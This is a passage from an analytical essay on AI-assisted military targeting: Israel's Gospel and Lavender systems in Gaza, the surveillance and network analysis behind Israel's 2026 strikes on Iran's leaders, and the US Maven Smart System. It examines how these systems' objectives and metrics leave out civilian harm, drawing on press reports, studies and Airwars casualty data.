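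Strikes on homes cannot be assumed to account for all of this proportion. Abraham's sources said in April 2024 that the army had stopped bombing junior militants at home on a large scale. Yet about 15 of every 16 people killed in the offensive that began in March 2025 were civilians, according to data from the conflict monitor ACLED in The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025). Unless the home strikes had resumed, other kinds of attack must have produced a similar or higher share of civilian deaths.

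The database investigation also reports that soon after 7 October, Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, began measuring success with a daily graph of militants killed, which he sent to his staff and they called the "war dashboard". One source compared it to officers watching a football score. Itzhak Brik, a retired general and former military ombudsman, said that this kind of measure encouraged soldiers to lie about whom they had killed. An intelligence source who accompanied ground troops said that people were "promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". Where that happened, dead civilians were counted as militants killed, as may also have happened in Operation Haymaker. The graph also left out new recruits. American intelligence estimates suggest that Hamas gained 15,000 during the war, more than the number of dead fighters in Israel's own database.

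## The Gospel and reported strikes to create civil pressure in Gaza

The Israeli army also uses software called Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel", to find buildings to bomb. It first used the tool in an operation in 2021. According to an IDF (2024) statement last updated in October 2026, the Gospel combines data from many datasets and points analysts to physical objects that may be linked to an armed group. As with Lavender, IDF rules require an analyst to check each suggestion independently, and an authorised officer must then approve the target.

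The data include drone footage, intercepted communications and records of how individuals and large groups move, according to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*. The Japan Times (2023) reported that once the military has approved targets, a separate program called Fire Factory calculates munition loads, ranks the targets, assigns them to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule.

+972 Magazine's sources divided the targets in Gaza into four categories. Tactical targets are ordinary military ones, such as rocket launchers, weapons stores and armed cells. Underground targets are mainly tunnels, some of which run beneath homes. The third category is the homes of individual militants, and the fourth is "power targets", which are high-rises and public buildings such as universities, banks and government offices.

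### Power targets

Three intelligence officers who had planned or carried out strikes on power targets before the current war said the purpose was to put "civil pressure" on Hamas. One source said destroying such a building would "create a shock" and "lead civilians to put pressure on Hamas". Another said his superiors asked for "high-rise buildings with half a floor that can be attributed to Hamas", such as a spokesperson's office or a place where operatives met. He took the link to Hamas as an excuse for causing a lot of destruction.

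The army first publicly defined power targets in Gaza in 2014, when it bombed four buildings in the last four days of that year's war. Security officials said they wanted to show Palestinians that "nothing is immune anymore" and to push Hamas towards a ceasefire. In November 2018 the air force bombed high-rises, shopping centres and a Hamas-affiliated television station. In 2021 it hit nine power targets, all high-rises. According to +972 Magazine's sources, they included the Al-Jalaa Tower, where the Associated Press and Al Jazeera had offices. The army said Hamas was using the tower for military purposes.

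In the first five days of the war that began in October 2023, the army struck 2,687 targets and classed 1,329 of them, almost half, as power targets, according to the IDF spokesperson. The increase from nine is so large that the category had probably widened. The army counted 494 power targets in two neighbourhoods of Gaza City, which seems too many if the term still meant only towers and public buildings. If the category did widen, the officers' account of why the army bombed towers may not apply to all 1,329 targets.

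Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, said all the attacks on these neighbourhoods had a legitimate military target, but also that the air force had attacked "on a large scale and not in a surgical manner". The IDF spokesperson said the strikes had damaged headquarters and other assets that armed groups kept inside residential buildings. The officers who described the pressure campaign do not really dispute this. One said the army would never hit a high-rise without "something we can define as a military target". He objected that the target was usually worth far too little to justify sending six planes with several tons of bombs to bring down an entire building.

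### Emptying the buildings first

Until October 2023, army procedures allowed strikes on power targets only when the buildings were empty. Evacuation took two to three hours, during which soldiers telephoned residents, fired warning missiles and checked drone footage to see that people were leaving. Planners assumed there would be no civilian deaths, so they did not worry about them.

The army seems to have dropped this requirement after 7 October. Tishler said it no longer fired warning projectiles at roofs "where there is an enemy", because that practice was for short rounds of fighting, not war. +972 Magazine found that the air force had destroyed two residential high-rises without warning. Residents of one, the 12-storey Al-Taj building, said about 120 people were buried under it on 25 October. Six days later, a strike on the Al-Mohandseen building, which was sheltering displaced people,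 killed at least 30 and perhaps more than 150.

+972 Magazine assumes these were power targets, but the army did not answer its questions about specific attacks. The army said it had made more than 25,000 phone calls to people at or near targets and had sent millions of messages and leaflets. The evidence suggests the army stopped emptying every building, but not that it stopped warning people altogether.

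The pace of the bombing may be part of the reason. The army was striking about 266 power targets a day. If drones had watched a two- to three-hour evacuation at each one, the army would have had to monitor 22 to 33 sites at once, day and night.

### The Dahiya doctrine

+972 Magazine traces power targets to the Dahiya doctrine, named after a Hezbollah stronghold in Beirut that Israel bombed in 2006. Gadi Eisenkot, then head of the IDF's Northern Command, described the doctrine in a 2008 interview. *The IDF's New Response Policy vis-à-vis Hizbollah*, a commentary by Zaki Shalom of Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, quotes him at length. Eisenkot said that any village from which Hezbollah fired would suffer what Dahiya had suffered, and that Israel would use "disproportionate force". He regarded such villages as army bases. He argued that hunting launchers one by one was "total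 nonsense" because Hezbollah had thousands of rockets.

The same month, Gabriel Siboni, a reserve colonel, made a similar proposal in *Disproportionate Force*. He wanted Israel to strike both Hezbollah's military capabilities and "economic interests and the centers of civilian power" in Lebanon, so that decision-makers there would remember the attack. In another article, he added that a long and expensive reconstruction would keep the enemy busy.

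In these passages, neither man proposed turning civilians against Hezbollah. Eisenkot later came closer to that idea in *A Changed Threat?* (2010), where he called the support of Lebanon's Shiite population Hezbollah's main "center of gravity". He thought Hezbollah's leaders would hesitate before firing from Shiite areas again because that population had gone through a trauma in 2006.

In the same article, Eisenkot rejected the charge that he had planned to punish civilians. He said he had meant a severe blow "to Hizbollah, not to the civilians", and only after the population had left. In 2006, he wrote, Israel waited 18 hours after telling everyone nearby to leave before bombing two buildings used by Hezbollah's leader, although a surprise attack would have been more effective. But in his other example, Hezbollah had hidden rockets in its members' homes, and an IDF study predicted that bombing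 the homes would kill 200 to 500 civilians. The army recommended evacuating the area first but was overruled. Eisenkot wrote that overruling it had been the right decision.

Shalom thought the doctrine was meant to deter, but he doubted that it would work. Eisenkot had not made clear whether Israel would warn the villagers, or what it would do if they stayed. Shalom thought Israel would probably be unwilling to carry out the threat, which would leave its deterrence weaker than before. Such a threat harms nobody if it works, but if it fails, a government that wants to remain credible has a reason to carry it out.

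Eisenkot still considers the doctrine relevant, according to The Jerusalem Post, which followed him on a campaign visit to the Lebanese border. He said that Israel should evacuate people from Hezbollah's strongholds for their "own protection" and then destroy thousands of targets there. He again called the Shiite population Hezbollah's centre of gravity, and he described the flight of Dahiya's residents to Christian areas that hate them as "the greatest humiliation". His views may soon matter more because, according to *Israel's Eisenkot announces new government, set to unseat Netanyahu* (Lubell and Scheer, 2026), he told Israel's president on 6 December 2026 that he had formed a government. A confidence vote expected within days will decide whether he replaces Benjamin Netanyahu.

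Some observers think Israel's aim has since changed. In *Rubble is Israel’s Doctrine, Not a Case of Improvisation*, Brown (2026) argues that Israel now destroys towns to keep its enemies from rebuilding their forces there, and not only to deter them. He expects this approach to outlast Netanyahu. On Brown's reading, the destruction would serve its purpose even if it created no civil pressure.

### Whether civilian loss was the means

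If planners wanted civil pressure, the strike was meant to deprive residents of their homes, make them angry at Hamas, and so change what Hamas did. The residents' loss was the means, so the objective creates a control incentive to bring it about, though not necessarily an incentive to kill. As long as the army emptied the towers first, the plan required people to lose their homes or offices, but not their lives. The same is true of Eisenkot's evacuated villages. Evacuation can save almost everyone without weakening the planner's reason to destroy the homes. In his campaign remarks, the evacuation itself also adds to the pressure.

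A small bomb that destroyed Hamas's half floor and left the rest of the tower standing would satisfy a planner who wanted the office gone, but not one who wanted civil pressure, because the pressure comes from destroying the rest of the tower. According to one of +972 Magazine's sources, the army could sometimes have hit whatever was related to Hamas with more accurate weapons in 2021, but it "knocked down a high-rise for the sake of knocking down a high-rise".

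The sources' testimony is fairly strong evidence that some planners before 2023 wanted the civilian loss itself. Saving money is not a convincing reason to bring down a whole tower, since doing so took six planes. The army may have suspected that Hamas was also using other floors, but the sources do not describe that as the usual reason. Their testimony is weaker evidence about October 2023, because the officers who explained the purpose were describing earlier operations.

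On this account, a system that finds a floor linked to Hamas provides a justification for the strike, but the link is not the reason for it. Requiring a military link protects a building that has one only if the link is hard to find. A former intelligence official said that every building in Gaza has "something of Hamas in it". Suppose that a city has 1,000 towers, 900 of them with such a link, and that analysts working by hand can document 20 links a year. The requirement then protects 980 towers in the first year, but the same requirement protects only 100 if software documents all 900 links in a week.

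There is no public evidence that anyone designed the Gospel to create civil pressure, or that it scores a building higher if more families live there or if its collapse would frighten more people. The IDF says the tool looks for objects with a possible military affiliation, and the officers say it recommends places such as the homes of suspected militants. One source called the mass production of targets a realisation of the Dahiya doctrine, but that is a judgement about how the army used the system's output. A military link is also not enough to make a strike lawful, because pressure on civilians does not count as a military advantage.

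### Counting targets

The evidence that the army wanted targets quickly is much better, because its own leaders said so. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in 2021 "the machine produced 100 targets in one day". In November 2023 the IDF said that the Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". It now says that the tool cannot "select or generate targets" on its own. The two descriptions are compatible if the IDF earlier used "targets" to mean suggestions that an analyst had yet to check.

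Speed mattered because the air force had run out of targets before. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that attacking 100 to 200 targets a day had left none of military value after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. NZ Herald reported that the list ran low again in 2023, and the army used the Gospel to add hundreds of targets quickly and keep up the pace of attacks. The Times of Israel reported that the IDF announced 1,200 new targets around the start of its ground offensive.

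The Gospel cannot have produced all the targets the army bombed. Ynet's *Seek and destroy* reported that the army's Target Directorate, which uses the Gospel, produced about 150 targets a day. At that rate, it would have produced 5,250 over the first 35 days of the war, about a third of the 15,000 targets the army said it had attacked. Most of the others probably came from the several thousand the directorate had on file before the war, or from troops in the field.

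An officer who had worked in the directorate said staff followed a checklist, had no time to study a target in depth, and felt they were "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". The number of targets is a poor measure of military progress because a rocket launcher and a press office each add one to the total.

Suchman, who studies military technology, argues that the war in Gaza changed the case for AI targeting from greater precision to faster destruction. She cites the IDF spokesperson Daniel Hagari, who said "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". The IDF maintains that the Gospel serves both aims, and a senior intelligence official said it allowed great damage to the enemy with minimal damage to non-combatants. A single strike could do both, but the number of targets the system produces is not evidence of its accuracy.

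Counting targets also provides a more mundane explanation for the 1,329 power targets. Buildings do not move or hide, and if almost all of them have some link to Hamas, they are among the easiest targets to add to a list. A unit judged by how many targets it produces would propose a great many buildings even if nobody in it cared about civil pressure. This could explain why so many buildings were on the list in October 2023, but it is a weaker explanation for why the army took down nine whole towers in 2021 when it could reportedly have hit them more narrowly.

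### Whether bombing turns civilians against their rulers

The source who described the nine towers of 2021 said the strikes "didn't work". He had followed Hamas closely and had heard firsthand how little its leaders cared about the civilians or the buildings. Two other sources said Hamas's leaders understand that Israeli harm to civilians "gives them legitimacy in fighting". If they are right, the strikes may have helped Hamas. These are the impressions of a few intelligence officers, but the officers had little reason to play down the success of their own side's operations.

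Eisenkot's best evidence for the doctrine is that Hezbollah did not attack across the border for three and a half years after the 2006 war. But by his own account, the Lebanese army and United Nations troops moved into the border area during that time, and Hezbollah doubled its stock of some types of rocket. Hezbollah has since fired on northern Israel again. Fear of another war may have restrained its leaders for a time, but that would not show that Lebanese civilians had pressured them.

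His article also contains a counterexample. He wrote that Israel's enemies attacked its civilians because they believed fear and damage would bring political success. In March 2002, the worst month of the second Palestinian uprising, 138 Israelis died, and Israel responded with a large offensive in the West Bank.

Research on other wars is mixed, but mostly unfavourable to the idea that strikes can create civil pressure. *Bombing to Win* (Pape, 1996) examined twentieth-century air campaigns and concluded that punishing civilians seldom made them rise against their government or made the government give in. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) found that bombing South Vietnamese hamlets shifted control towards the Viet Cong. By contrast, *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall, 2009) compared Chechen villages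 shelled by Russian artillery with similar villages that were not, and found that insurgent attacks fell in the shelled ones. That could have happened because fighters left or lost the means to attack, without any pressure from the villagers. None of the three studied the demolition of evacuated towers, which kills far fewer people and might provoke less anger or less fear.

The practice might have continued even if it failed to influence Hamas. A security source told +972 Magazine that the 2021 strikes were also meant to give the Israeli public "a victory image", which a collapsing tower could provide however Hamas responded. The newspaper Haaretz revealed that soldiers used fake social media accounts during that operation to show Israelis footage of the damage in Gaza.

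## Finding Iran's leaders through their guards and contacts

Israel used software in Gaza to choose among many thousands of people and buildings, but in Iran it already knew which leaders it wanted to kill and had to find out where they would be. On 28 February 2026, at the start of a joint war with the United States, Israeli jets bombed the Tehran compound where Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989, lived and worked. The strike killed him and many of the country's top commanders. That night President Donald Trump credited US intelligence and "Highly Sophisticated Tracking Systems", according to Al-Monitor's *'Thought they'd never be caught'* (2026).

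Most public information about the search comes from anonymous officials, many of them Israeli, who had reasons to advertise a success and to hide methods still in use. These officials agree that Israel got much of the information it needed by watching the people around the leaders.

### Bodyguards' phones in the June 2025 war

The clearest example comes from the 12-day war of June 2025. *Targeting Iran's leaders, Israel found a weak link*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Deccan Herald, draws on interviews with nine Israeli officials and seven Iranians. Two of the Iranians belonged to the Revolutionary Guard, the military force that protects the leadership.

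On 16 June, Iran's Supreme National Security Council met in a bunker 100 feet below a mountain slope in Tehran. President Masoud Pezeshkian and the others arrived in separate cars without phones. Israeli jets still dropped six bombs on the bunker's entrances. The leaders survived, but a few guards died. Iranian officials later discovered that Israel had located the meeting through the phones of bodyguards waiting outside. Iran had banned guards from carrying phones after the first day of the war, but someone had ignored the ban.

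Khamenei had ordered large contingents of bodyguards because he feared assassins on the ground. The additional guards carried phones, and some posted on social media. An Israeli defence official said, "Using so many bodyguards is a weakness that we imposed on them."

It is less clear how many leaders Israel found this way. Sasan Karimi, a former Iranian official, said Israel had traced most senior officials and commanders through the phones of their guards, drivers and contacts. Ahmad Vahidi, then the new head of the Revolutionary Guard, put more weight on satellites and electronic data in general. Accounts of individual strikes also conflict. The New York Times reported that Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guard's aerospace force, died in a bunker. But The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* cites a former Israeli officer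 who said Israel had adjusted the strike as Hajizadeh moved from an office to a nearby apartment.

### Cameras, messages and a new search platform

Two people told the Financial Times that Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years before it killed Khamenei (republished in The Irish Times as *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution*). One camera showed where his guards parked their own cars. Software added details to a file on each guard, including his address, hours, route to work and the official he usually protected. The files recorded the guards' patterns of life rather than the target's, but once analysts knew whom a guard protected, his movements could reveal where that official was.

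Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer's reporters that Israel had also penetrated payment platforms, phone calls, the security forces' own databases and Iran's central communications hubs. Iran had made itself easier to spy on by routing communications through these hubs so that it could cut off the internet. A former Western intelligence official said that secret access to such a hub would let Israel collect the emails, messages and calls of guards, advisers and relatives.

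The same officials said Israel searches all this material with a new, classified AI platform that looks for clues to leaders' whereabouts and behaviour. Raz Zimmt, a former Israeli intelligence officer, said AI had let Israel use data that was always available but had been impossible to process. Nobody has published the platform's design or error rate. It may score people, as Lavender reportedly did, or it may only retrieve and connect records for an analyst to read. If its task is to locate named leaders, as the officials say, its objective neither rewards nor penalizes harm to the people whose data it uses.

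### The human source and the second officer

Israeli intelligence had followed the meetings of Khamenei and his closest advisers for much of the previous year. In late February it learned that a meeting planned for the evening of the 28th had moved to the morning, and planners changed the time of the attack. Hacked cameras and phone networks showed that senior officials were on their way. The Americans had more concrete intelligence from a human source, according to two people who spoke to the Financial Times. The CIA declined to comment.

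Israeli doctrine also requires two senior officers to independently confirm, with high certainty, that the target is present and who is with him. This is very different from the 20-second check that one officer said he gave each of Lavender's suggestions.

A second check is more useful when its information comes from a different source than the first. Suppose two officers each wrongly confirm an absent target one time in ten. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong one time in a hundred. But if both relied on the same hacked phone, and its owner had lent it to a colleague, the second officer would probably repeat the first one's mistake. An informant in the building can also be wrong, but seldom for the same reason as a phone.

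The check does protect bystanders from strikes that miss their target altogether. It provides no reason to spare the people who are with him.

The search did not always succeed. In early March, Israel bombed a building in Qom where it expected to find dozens of members of the Assembly of Experts, the body that chooses the supreme leader, but they had met online. An Israeli defence official said afterwards that the aim had been to prevent the meeting, not to kill the members.

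Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, has been much harder to find. By August he had reportedly not used a phone or computer for more than 150 days, and Israel and the United States were relying on spies and leakers to learn whether he had survived the February strike and, if so, where he was, according to Ynet's *Hasn't used a phone, computer for over 150 days* (2026).

### Social network analysis and an invented family

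A person familiar with the effort told the Financial Times that Israel used social network analysis to search billions of data points for "unlikely centres of decision-making gravity" and for new people to watch and kill. The method treats people as points and their observed contacts as links, then measures each person's position in the network.

The simplest measure is degree, the number of people someone is directly linked to. Another is betweenness, which counts how often someone lies on the shortest chain of links between two other people. A minister with a large staff has a high degree, while an aide who is the only contact between the ministry and a militia may have few links but a high betweenness. The method appeals to intelligence services mainly because it can identify people like this aide, whose title would not reveal his importance.

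The same calculation can pick out someone with no military role. In an invented example, there are two groups of three fighters, and everyone in each group calls everyone else in it. Leila, a civilian, calls her husband in one group and her brother in the other, and analysts see no other contact between the groups.

| Person | Degree | Betweenness | Largest connected group left if this person is removed |
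|---|---|---|---|
| Leila | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Her husband | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Her brother | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Each of the other four fighters | 2 | 0 | 6 |

Every chain between the two groups of fighters passes through Leila, including those linking each of the nine pairs with one fighter from each group. She therefore has the highest betweenness of the seven people, although nobody has fewer links. Removing her would also break up the network more than removing anyone else. But if she talks to the two men only about family, her death would not interrupt any orders.

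Her score could also be high only because the analysts missed one link. Suppose her husband and brother talk at family dinners, where neither uses a phone. Adding that link to the diagram cuts her betweenness from nine to zero, because the shortest chain between the groups now runs directly from one man to the other. Removing her would then leave all six fighters connected.

Leila might of course really be carrying messages, and the diagram would look exactly the same.

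### What research on network removal tries to maximise

No public evidence shows which measures Israel uses, but published research describes what such methods usually optimise. *Identification of Authoritative Nodes and Dismantling of Illicit Networks* (2025) describes the common problem as finding the people whose removal would most weaken a network. Much of this research is for police forces, and "removal" generally means arrest.

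Darmadi, Nguyen and Wilson (2026), in *Efficient Disruption of Criminal Networks through Multi-Objective Genetic Algorithms*, used records of meetings and phone calls from an investigation of the Sicilian Mafia. Their objective was to break up the largest connected group and to choose people near a police headquarters. Distance stands for the cost to the police, but the distances are not real because the researchers placed everyone on the map at random. The objective has no term for harm to anyone else. The five people whom their two methods chose most often included a boss, but also an entrepreneur and a pharmacist whom the records list as a Mafia member. The entrepreneur had higher betweenness than one of the Mafia family's executives.

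The missing term matters less for arrests, because a court can release someone the police took by mistake. It would matter much more if someone used the same objective to choose whom to bomb. Darmadi and colleagues write that their method can accommodate further objectives, so they left this one out by choice.

*Shaping Operations to Attack Robust Terror Networks* (Callahan, Shakarian and colleagues, 2012), a paper from the US Military Academy at West Point, proposes making an armed group more dependent on a single leader, so that it will struggle to replace him when he is gone. In five terrorist networks, removing at most 12% of the members raised the paper's measure of this dependence by 17% to 45%. The paper stresses that targeting someone need not mean killing him, and that a captured member may provide intelligence.

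Callahan and colleagues also include a "no strike" list of people whom the method may not select. Someone might be listed for practical reasons, such as being politically sensitive, having left the country, being an intelligence source or being someone the attacker does not know enough about to find. Civilian status is not among their examples. A user could add every known civilian, and the list would then act as a constraint, but it would protect Leila only if someone had already recognised that she was a civilian.

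These objectives also omit many later effects, as some of the researchers acknowledge. Callahan and colleagues warn that breaking up a group can leave smaller and more radical ones, and that some leaders restrain their followers. In *The Paradox of Intervention*, van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees (2025) used 17 years of Dutch police intelligence to build a model in which criminals could form new links after others were removed. Simulated arrests of people with high betweenness reduced crime at first, but the effect faded. Some interventions increased criminal activity and made the network harder to see. *Explainable multi-agent learning for adaptive terrorist network disruption* also cautions that damage to a terrorist network may be temporary.

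### Using an associate and harming one

A guard whose phone reveals a meeting is useful to the attacker only while he keeps carrying it, and killing him early would probably alert the official he protects. The attacker therefore has a reason to leave him alone until the strike, but no reason to spare him during the strike itself. The guards who died at the bunker in June 2025 had been useful to Israel as sources of information, but their deaths gained it nothing because the leaders inside survived.

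An attacker can also act on associates without injuring them. According to The Irish Times, Israel interfered with about a dozen mobile phone towers near Khamenei's compound so that his guards' phones would seem busy to anyone calling with a warning. The strike was more likely to succeed if the guards weren't warned, so the objective created a control incentive on what they knew. The Israeli official's remark about imposing bodyguards on Iran describes a similar effect, in which threats led Khamenei to surround officials with people whom Israel could track.

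In some plans, harming an associate is a way to get information. *A New Framework for Network Disruption* (2011) suggests that removing the more accessible members of a terrorist network could make its hidden leaders more visible. Under that objective, the accessible members' usefulness for finding leaders no longer protects them. If one of them were a driver or a cousin with no part in the fighting, that objective would reward removing him because he was easy to reach.

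Nothing published about the February strike suggests that Israel harmed anyone to find Khamenei, or that a particular relative gave away his position.

### The relatives and staff who died with Khamenei

Airwars (2026) identified four of Khamenei's relatives killed in the compound: his daughter Bushra, her 14-month-old daughter Zahra, a son-in-law and Mojtaba's wife. In *Which Khamenei family members were killed at start of war?*, Williams (2026) reports that Mojtaba confirmed these deaths in a message read on state television. Some Iranian media had also announced the death of Khamenei's wife, but the Fars news agency later said she was alive.

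Airwars also recorded the deaths of three of the compound's staff, a gardener and two administrative assistants who were changing shifts. It described a fourth employee, an old household servant, but left this person off its list of victims. That brings the civilian total to seven or eight. Airwars classed two members of another official's office as contested because they may have belonged to the Revolutionary Guard.

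Airwars counted Khamenei, who commanded the armed forces, as a militant. It also counted his two bodyguards as militants because they served in the Revolutionary Guard. A later section discusses the legal status of guards and relatives in more detail. Including the generals and other military personnel Airwars names, at least 19 militants died. More civilians may have died than have been named, but the known ratio of civilian to militant deaths is far lower than in the strikes on Gaza homes that killed a whole family to reach one junior fighter.

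Accounts differ on where Khamenei was. Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he was with family members on an above-ground floor of his residence, while Trump said the Iranians were meeting for breakfast. Both could be roughly right, since the residence and offices shared a compound. Either way, the strike reportedly took place that morning because senior officials were meeting, and the family's deaths did not advance the aim of killing those officials.

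Israel may have known that relatives were there, because its doctrine requires officers to establish who is with a target. Khamenei and his advisers met almost every week, sometimes in other places, so Israel might have been able to kill them at a later meeting without killing his family. But Israeli and American planners expected the leaders to go underground once the war began, and Khamenei had two bunkers that Israel's bombs could not reach, so waiting could have meant losing the chance to kill him. The published accounts do not show whether anyone weighed that risk against the lives of the people in the house.

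### A widening circle of targets

The killings continued after the first day. By the end of March, the Israeli military had counted more than 250 other "senior Iranian officials" killed, or about eight a day, though the count depends on whom the military regards as senior. US forces also carried out strikes in the war but left targeting the leaders to Israel. A US official said this division reflected each side's capabilities, not a legal obstacle.

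Some experts worry that Israel's skill at such killings encourages it to target a wider range of people. Ariel Levite, an Israeli security expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said Israel had turned an occasional necessity into a strategy. Sima Shine, a former Mossad official, told the Financial Times that success increases the appetite for more. She said Israel had long treated enemy heads of state as off limits, even in war, but that this changed after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The South China Morning Post's *Assassinations unleashed under Trump haunt Iran war endgame* (2026) describes a new paradigm in international relations and also cites the US capture of Venezuela's president.

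Software could contribute to this by making each search quicker. If finding a person takes an afternoon instead of months, even lower-ranking people become worth pursuing. Network analysis can also add names by ranking the contacts of people already on the list.

Target lists can also shrink. In planning for the June 2025 strikes, an Israeli team began with 400 Iranian nuclear scientists and cut the list to 100, mainly by using documents stolen from Iran's nuclear archive. Iran said that Israel killed 13. The team had considered what each man had worked on, which it could not have learned from call records. But planners also thought they could hit only 20 to 25 people in the opening strike, so it is unclear how much of the restraint came from judgement and how much from limited opportunity.

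### Whether killing leaders achieves its purpose

Research on insurgencies offers some support for targeting leaders. Johnston (2012), in *Does Decapitation Work?*, found that campaigns against insurgents were more likely to end quickly when governments killed or captured the leaders. He argued that earlier, more pessimistic studies had relied on unsystematic evidence and poor research design. A summary of his work from Harvard's Belfer Center adds that there is little evidence that the tactic provokes more violence in revenge, though it may work better as part of a larger strategy.

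It is doubtful how far this applies to Iran. Price argues in *Targeting Top Terrorists* that terrorist groups are especially vulnerable because they are violent, secretive and built around shared values, which makes a leader hard to replace. Iran, as a state, has ministries, ranks and a procedure for succession, and it named Mojtaba Khamenei as leader about a week after his father's death. But secretive groups can sometimes act as quickly. Al-Qaeda in Iraq took about a week to replace Abu Musab al-Zarqawi in 2006.

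The tactic has few precedents against a state, according to Northeastern University's *Israel is rapidly killing Iran's top leaders* (2026). The article also notes that Hezbollah kept firing rockets after Israel killed its leader, and that Hamas still controlled half of Gaza.

Israel's aims in Iran included ending the threat from the country's missiles and allied militias and weakening the government until it could fall, but the early results were poor. After a month, senior Israeli officials described the government as battered but stable. More militant subordinates had often replaced the leaders who were killed, and the hoped-for street protests had not happened. Trump nonetheless told reporters that the war had achieved regime change, because the new leaders were "all very different", a standard that any replacement would meet, even a more hostile one.

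The count of officials killed has the same defect. It rises by one when a strike kills a cautious general, even if a reckless one replaces him. If Israel then kills the successor, the count rises again.

Mojtaba Khamenei lost his father, wife, sister and niece in the strike that led to his appointment. After his father's funeral in July, he called vengeance "the will of our nation", according to The Week's *Who are the 13 world leaders in Iran's kill list?* (2026). By October he was urging greater use of AI to strengthen Iran's security, according to The National's *Iran's supreme leader calls for greater use of AI to strengthen security* (2026). This does not prove that the killings made Iran's leadership more militant. A country under heavy bombing might have promoted hardliners anyway, and Ali Khamenei had refused to compromise with the United States for more than three decades.

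## Project Maven, from Somalia and Syria to Iran

While Israel hunted Iran's leaders in early 2026, US forces bombed thousands of other targets there with the help of the Maven Smart System. The platform grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017 to analyse drone video. The project was first meant to reduce the need for staff. *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017), Trajectory Magazine's report on a speech by the project's leader, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, noted that adding 1,000 more intelligence analysts was not feasible.

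### From drone video to a targeting platform

Maven began with object detection. A model trained on labelled video frames marks vehicles, buildings and people in new footage. Training rewards agreement with the labels, so marking a pickup truck as a vehicle counts as correct whether the truck is carrying a machine gun or farm workers.

Developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. The military introduced them in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Google, the first commercial partner, left in 2018 after protests over its involvement, and the data company Palantir took over.

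Palantir's Maven Smart System combines these detections with other data and follows a target from discovery to attack. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it with at least 21 companies in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised finding and identifying possible targets, ruling out unlawful ones, ranking the rest, assigning them to firing units and firing. The software highlights images for analysts, then sends a proposed target to the officers who must approve it. It can also store assessments of strike damage.

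Later versions do more of the planning. In a demonstration described in an AFP report in Dawn, the system turned an observed threat into a targeting workflow, weighed the forces available and gave a commander options. Users could also question it in ordinary language through Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Pentagon has since fallen out with the company. Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*, citing The Washington Post, reports that the platform ranked targets in real time. The published accounts do not explain what raises or lowers a target's rank.

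The Maven Smart System had 20,000 active users in 2025, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, and more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make the system a "programme of record", which gives it stable long-term funding.

### What its users measure

The best-known claim about Maven is that 20 people can now do targeting work that once took 2,000. The larger figure refers to the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a cell many people consider the most efficient in US military history. Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps matched that cell's performance with about 20 people, but she does not give an error rate for either team. The corps also refined the system largely in exercises that end with live fire at practice targets, where a mistake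 cannot kill a civilian.

A second measure is decisions per hour. In 2024 army leaders hoped that the system would let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour. According to Airwars, the admiral then in charge of the agency that ran Maven later said the system could already do this. If 20 people each made decisions alone and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds per decision. That is longer than the 20 seconds one Israeli officer said he spent on a Lavender target, but not long enough to look for much new evidence. The measure has the advantage of also counting decisions to dismiss a target, so it does not reward striking over holding back, but it does discourage taking time to check before deciding.

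These measures influenced the system's design as well as its publicity. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the system, judged its developers by what Probasco calls "the efficiency of targeting" rather than by software milestones. This was sensible because it stopped them from counting finished features as progress.

But suppose two teams each make 1,000 decisions an hour, and one of them mistakenly approves strikes on five schools. The two teams would score the same on staff, speed and targets struck. By the test described earlier, these measures don't account for civilian harm, except that each mistaken strike increases the number of targets struck.

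Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, thinks the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that without that check a military cannot say whether its tools are making things better or worse. US Africa Command now publishes less of the information such a check would need. According to DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, the command counted at least 104 air strikes in Somalia in the first eleven months of 2026, but it stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

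### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept tried to fill part of this gap with a study of earlier strikes in Somalia. Shabibi's two accounts of the study, *Maven's dawn* and The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, compare the two years before Maven reached Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed, with the two years after. The first three rows below come from a summary of the study, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row follows from the first two.

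| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore reflect the larger number of strikes, and about 19 reflect the rise in deaths per strike.

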